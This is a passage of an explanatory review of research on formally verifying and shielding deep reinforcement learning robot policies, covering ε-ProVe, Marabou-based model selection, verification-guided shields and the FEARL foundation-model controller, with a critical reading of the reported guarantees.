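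Random sampling is a much simpler alternative to CountingProVe. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) tested a million random inputs on the ACAS Xu network just mentioned and counted the failures. This gave a violation rate of 2.65 percent in half a second. The estimate has a guarantee too, since by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, it lies within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate with 99.2 percent confidence. Four hours of CountingProVe seem hard to justify for estimating a violation rate of this size.

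ε-ProVe, an algorithm that Marzari and colleagues introduce in the same work, finds where the safe inputs are, which a random sample alone does not show. It tests 3,500 random points in a box, accepts the box as safe if all of them obey the rule, and splits it if the results are mixed. With 99.9 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of each accepted box is unsafe. On ACAS Xu, it found nearly all of the safe area in at most half a minute. A shield can later use the resulting list of boxes. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), by other researchers, presents a method that gave tighter bounds in less time than ε-ProVe on 13 of 36 ACAS Xu problems, and its bounds are certain instead of probable.

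### Where the unsafe inputs are

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used ProVe to study adversarial inputs, which differ slightly from ordinary inputs but make a network err. They divided the input space into small regions and computed the violation rate in each, which they called the Adversarial Rate. They trained thousands of agents on two tasks, but most of the averages they report come from the best four or five.

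One task is Jumping World, a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The agent senses obstacles in the four neighbouring cells but knows its own position only roughly. Moves always succeed, so an agent that never steps towards a detected obstacle can't collide, and an Adversarial Rate of zero would prove it safe. In the other task, a TurtleBot with 15 laser readings navigates without a map.

They tested 25 Jumping World agents for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions, but ProVe found unsafe inputs for all five training seeds (a seed fixes the random starting weights), with violation rates of 0.05 to 0.09 percent. When the agents started close to these inputs, they collided about 1 to 2 percent of the time. If the agents had met all inputs equally often, each should have met dozens of unsafe inputs in 120,000 actions, or somewhat fewer if obstacles were often out of range. They apparently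 met unsafe inputs much less often than that, so the violation rate overstated the risk here, as Corsi had expected.

The TurtleBot agents collided in 1 to 2 percent of ordinary tests and in 17 to 23 percent of tests that started near unsafe inputs. Agents trained with TD3, an algorithm that works quite differently from PPO, showed the same pattern.

Larger networks had more unsafe inputs:

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Jumping World | TurtleBot |
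|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% | 1.69% |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% | 2.14% |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% | 2.52% |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20% | 4.59% |

Corsi and colleagues conclude that small networks may be preferable where safety matters. Small networks would also be easier to verify. The trend is the same in both tasks, but each figure is an average over four agents. For the TurtleBot, the differences among the three smaller sizes are well within the spread between agents. The activation function had no consistent effect. Swish, for example, gave the lowest rate in Jumping World and the highest on the TurtleBot.

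The unsafe regions also moved during training. In one Jumping World agent, the rate in one corner of the grid fell to zero within 40 training updates, while the rate near the opposite corner rose about tenfold over 60 updates. The agent's performance hardly changed during this period. Retraining an agent on the places where it fails may therefore just move the failures elsewhere.

Agents that differed only in their random starting weights had unsafe regions in different places, even though no part of the grid is harder than another. To test this on the TurtleBot, Corsi and his co-authors started four agents near the unsafe inputs of another agent. The four collided in only 1 to 3 percent of cases, about as often as in ordinary tests. One agent's failures are therefore little use for judging another, so an engineer has to check each candidate network separately.

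## Choosing a policy to deploy and correcting it at run time

If policies trained in the same way fail in different places, an engineer can train many, check each one and deploy one that passes. Corsi calls this model selection. He tested it with Guy Amir of the Hebrew University, Katz, Harel and others in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir et al., 2022). They trained 780 policies for the TurtleBot using PPO, as well as DDQN, which estimates the value of each action, and REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts the policy directly. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, from 52 random seeds with five snapshots per seed. All 780 succeeded in at least 96 percent of training episodes, so their success rates gave no reason to prefer one over another.

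Amir and colleagues then used the verifier Marabou to check six properties of each policy, which took 4,680 queries. Three properties concern collisions. The robot must not move forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right, provided it has room to turn. The other three concern loops. The robot must not alternate between right and left turns forever, and it must not spin forever in either direction.

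### Checking several steps in one query

A collision takes one decision, but a full spin takes twelve 30° turns, so the verifier has to run twelve copies of the network in a row. Each copy needs sensor readings that fit the previous ones. Otherwise, the verifier might report a loop in which a wall vanishes between two turns. The robot has no map from which to calculate the correct readings.

Amir and colleagues solved this by spacing the seven laser beams 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. Call the readings $l_1$ to $l_7$, from left to right. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so the readings become

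$$l_2, l_3, l_4, l_5, l_6, l_7, l_8$$

and only $l_8$ is new. A full circle has twelve such directions, so twelve distances describe the surroundings for the whole spin, instead of 84 separate readings. After the twelfth turn the robot faces the way it started. The policy always gives the same answer to the same input, so if the obstacles and the target stay put, it will spin forever.

These queries are still slow. Each network has 32 ReLUs, so a twelve-step query, which uses twelve copies of the network, has 384. Collision queries usually took seconds and two-step loop queries took minutes, but twelve-step queries usually took hours. About 450 of the twelve-step queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

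The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, in which the verifier found a violation.

| Violation | DDQN | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left spin | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Endless right spin | 56 | 120 | 30 |

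752 of the 780 policies broke at least one collision property. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. Amir and colleagues ran some of the flawed policies on a physical TurtleBot and confirmed the bad behaviour.

Gradient attacks, which take less computation than verification, start from one input and change it step by step to make the network err. On the collision properties, such an attack found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. Gradient attacks also cannot prove that a policy has no violations.

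The two policies that passed verification have a limited safety guarantee, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forbidden action outscored the others by a set margin. For collisions, they made this margin larger than the gap between the best and second-best action in 75 percent of ordinary decisions. They used a margin to compare the three algorithms fairly, since the algorithms produce scores on different scales. But a robot still hits the wall if "forward" wins by less than the margin. The two policies may have such inputs, and more than 752 policies may be prone to collisions.

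Verification also helped choose between the remaining policies. Amir and colleagues searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each policy might still move forward, and called the inverse of this distance its "bravery". One policy would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other never did so at less than 0.88 metres. The braver policy is preferable because it can take shorter routes and reach targets close to an obstacle.

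### Choosing a policy for colonoscopy

The navigation policies had no safety limit during training. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, tested whether such a limit produces more policies that pass verification. Their agent steers a simulated camera capsule through a colon. The capsule moves forward at a constant 3 mm per second, and the agent can turn it up, down, left or right, or keep it straight. They reduced the camera image to a 4×4 grid of brightness values, which keeps the network small enough to verify. Bright squares usually mean the wall is close and reflecting the capsule's light.

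They trained one group with plain PPO and the other with Lagrangian PPO, which adjusts a penalty during training to keep the cost under a limit, here 500 per episode. Each step in contact with the wall added 1 to the cost. After training 5,000 policies on the hardest of four colon models, they verified the best 300 of each kind. The four hard properties forbid steering towards an edge of the image when the squares along that edge are bright.

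| Forbidden action | Plain PPO: policies that break the rule | Lagrangian PPO: policies that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that passed all four** | **0** | **3** |

Both methods reached the end of every colon in all trials, so the limit didn't reduce success. Three constrained policies passed every check and no plain PPO policy did, but this is weak evidence by itself, since all three passes would fall in the constrained group one time in eight by chance. The results for individual properties are stronger evidence, because every plain PPO policy could steer up into a bright wall, while 79 of the constrained policies never did. But the limit hardly helped with steering right, and 99 percent of the constrained policies still failed at least one check.

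Corsi and colleagues call the three remaining policies "completely safe", which is too strong. Their properties treat a square as dark if its brightness is at most 0.6 and as bright if it is at least 0.8, so an image with any square between these values falls outside all four checks. Differences of this size can matter, since in their own work changing one square by 0.18 switched a plain PPO policy from a safe action to a dangerous one. They also worked entirely in simulation and left real robots, changing light, fluids and polyps to later work.

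### When every policy fails

Model selection works only if at least one policy in the batch passes. Corsi expected in his thesis that one would, although he wrote in the same chapter that a 100 percent safe policy is often unlikely in DRL. The earlier pass rates were 2 in 780 and 3 in 300. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and found none safe on every input. The best five on one task had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

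They trained these policies with plain PPO, so the result doesn't test Corsi's full method of constrained training followed by selection, but it shows that an engineer can't rely on selection to find a passing policy. Even at the navigation study's PPO pass rate of 2 in 260, a batch of 250 would contain no passing policy about one time in seven.

Corsi's answer was a shield, a separate component that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it breaks a rule. A year earlier he had objected to hard-coded shields, both in training and in operation, because they limit what an agent can discover. The 2024 shield avoids most of this objection because it runs only after training and doesn't restrict what the agent can learn. It can still replace a good strategy with a poor one, since the safe action it guarantees may not be the best one, so an engineer has a reason to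 use it as little as possible.

The other reason is computing time. In Particle World, where an agent with four distance sensors crosses a small arena, a shield that ran at every step changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions. But it made an episode take 31 to 40 times as much computation. Corsi and colleagues therefore used verification to find out where the shield could stay off:

1. **Split the input space.** ε-ProVe, the sampling tool that lists safe boxes, divides the inputs into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that may be unsafe.
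2. **Verify the safe boxes.** Marabou checks each probably safe box. If it finds a violation, the box joins the unsafe list.
3. **Merge the unsafe boxes.** Particle World had about 60,000 of them on average, and searching such a long list at every step would waste the time saved. A clustering algorithm combines them into fewer, larger boxes. These may include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more than necessary, but no unsafe input drops out.
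4. **Simplify the description.** A solver rewrites the boxes as one short logical formula.
5. **Run the robot.** At each step, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe box, and starts the shield only if it does.

| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computation with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computation with the guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
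| Steps with the guided shield active | 29–45% | 1–3% for three policies, 53–62% for two |
| Check of the safe boxes | Formal | Sampling only |

The multiples are relative to the same policy without a shield. They depend heavily on the set-up, since the networks were tiny and the shield had to evaluate 1,000 formulas. The relative saving is more informative, at 41 to 65 percent in Particle World and 21 to 71 percent in mapless navigation. Still, the guided shield in Particle World ran far more often than a correction was needed.

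Marabou took about two hours per policy in Particle World, on a cluster with 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step in mapless navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. They also left the fourth step out of their timings because the formula was slightly slower to check than the list of boxes. Another weakness is that they typically counted violations only above a margin, as in the earlier navigation study. A box certified this way may still contain inputs where the unsafe action wins narrowly, and the shield would be off for those inputs.

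### Four problems with shields

All this assumes that the shield has a safe action to offer. Rules that are reasonable separately can conflict: a robot in a tight corner may have to avoid moving forward, backward and turning, while another rule forbids it to stand still. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem for robots whose speeds and turning angles can take any value in a range. Before deployment, they check that

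$$\forall o, h \;\; \exists a : \varphi(a, o, h)$$

In words, for every observation $o$ and every history $h$ that the shield stores, some action $a$ satisfies all the rules $\varphi$. Logicians call such rules realizable. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules before the robot moves.

Their navigation robot shows why testing can't replace this check. To keep the robot out of loops, one rule forbids it to repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps. The shield sorts actions into groups and counts two actions from the same group as a repeat. With three groups and a limit of 100 steps, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With 30 groups, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that it still could.

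A rule that refers to earlier steps can also keep the check from ever finishing. Kim and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the robot's next position is fully determined by its current position and action. They could then rewrite the rule so that it refers to the next step instead of earlier ones, and proved that the check always finishes for rules of this form.

Kim and colleagues tested the finished shield on a trained policy whose laser readings they had removed, so the policy could not detect obstacles. Without a shield, the robot collided in 78 percent of runs and reached the target in 22 percent. A shield against collisions cut the collisions to zero, but success rose only to 40 percent because the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the loop rule raised success to 47 percent. When the shield also chose the safe turn closest to the one the policy had selected,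 success reached 69 percent. About 1 percent of runs with the last two versions still ended in a collision, which the proof does not rule out because it covers the written rules, and those rules use only the sensor readings. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view and say that more laser beams could prevent them.

Kim and colleagues' work appeared at a conference in 2025, as did three other papers on shields by Corsi and his co-authors. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), by Andoni Rodríguez, Amir, Corsi, César Sánchez and Katz, covers shields whose rules include numerical conditions. Engineers often write shield rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express "always" and "at the next step", but standard LTL combines only statements that are true or false, such as "the robot has collided". The extended logic allows numerical conditions,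 for example that if the speed exceeds 2.5 now, the distance to the wall must exceed 1 at the next step. Corsi and colleagues used this technique to build the shields in their 2024 experiments.

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses the case where no shield can exist. Logicians treat building a shield as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system responds with actions. If the environment can always force a violation, the rules are unrealizable. Knowing only that they are unrealizable gives an engineer little help in repairing a long list of rules, so the paper aims to explain why the system loses.

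Rules can also change after deployment. A robot may need to stay farther from people than from furniture, for instance, and building a new shield for every distance would be slow. On his home page, Corsi lists a paper on this problem, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025). A parametric rule contains values that can vary.

### Foundation models as robot controllers

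The networks in all these studies are tiny by current standards. Many robot builders now start from foundation models, large networks already trained on huge collections of text, images or robot data. Corsi wrote in the abstract of his May 2025 talk that these models, together with models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, create new safety challenges. A month later he announced that he was joining SAFRON, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The acknowledgments in *SAFECAST* (2026), another team's work on detecting failures in robot foundation models, give the project's full name as Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments. Corsi wrote that such models "cannot simply be treated as black boxes".

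His main answer so far is FEARL, a 2026 system, although he and his co-authors do not say whether SAFRON funded it. No verifier can handle a foundation model, so Corsi and colleagues divide the controller in two. The foundation model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module combines this list with simple sensor data, such as laser distances or the robot's position, and chooses the action.

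They then verify only the small module, and require each rule to hold for every possible list of numbers. For example, if an obstacle is within 20 cm ahead, the module must not choose "forward", whatever the foundation model has passed on. A foundation model that misreads the scene can send the robot to the wrong target, but it can't make a correctly verified module break this rule. ε-ProVe checks the rules by sampling, so the certificates are probabilistic, and a shield covers the inputs it couldn't certify.

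| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

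With the shield on, there were no violations in any task. The ready-made model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, though Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. The shield replaced about nine times as many of the ready-made model's actions as of the custom model's, even though the ready-made model had a larger certified share. The certified share, like the violation rate, measures volume, so it is a poor guide to how much a shield will interfere.

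They prove an upper limit on how much the shield can reduce the reward, $T \, \bar{d} \, \mu \, R_{\max}$. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\mu$ is the uncertified share of inputs, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, and $\bar{d}$, which is at least 1, grows as the robot concentrates on fewer inputs. For the indoor robot with the custom model, $T$ is 500 and $\mu$ is 0.211, so the limit is at least 105 times the highest possible return. This limit is too loose to explain why the measured loss was small.

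Corsi and colleagues also moved a version of the indoor policy to a real robot without retraining it. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached the target 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it reached the target equally often but collided in 28 percent of runs. In one case the tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot got lost, but it still avoided the obstacles because the shield relies only on the laser. The result is encouraging, though 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 percent.

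FEARL can enforce only rules that engineers can state in terms of simple sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. To follow that rule, the robot has to recognise the cup and the edge in the camera image, and it uses the foundation model for this, which they can't verify.
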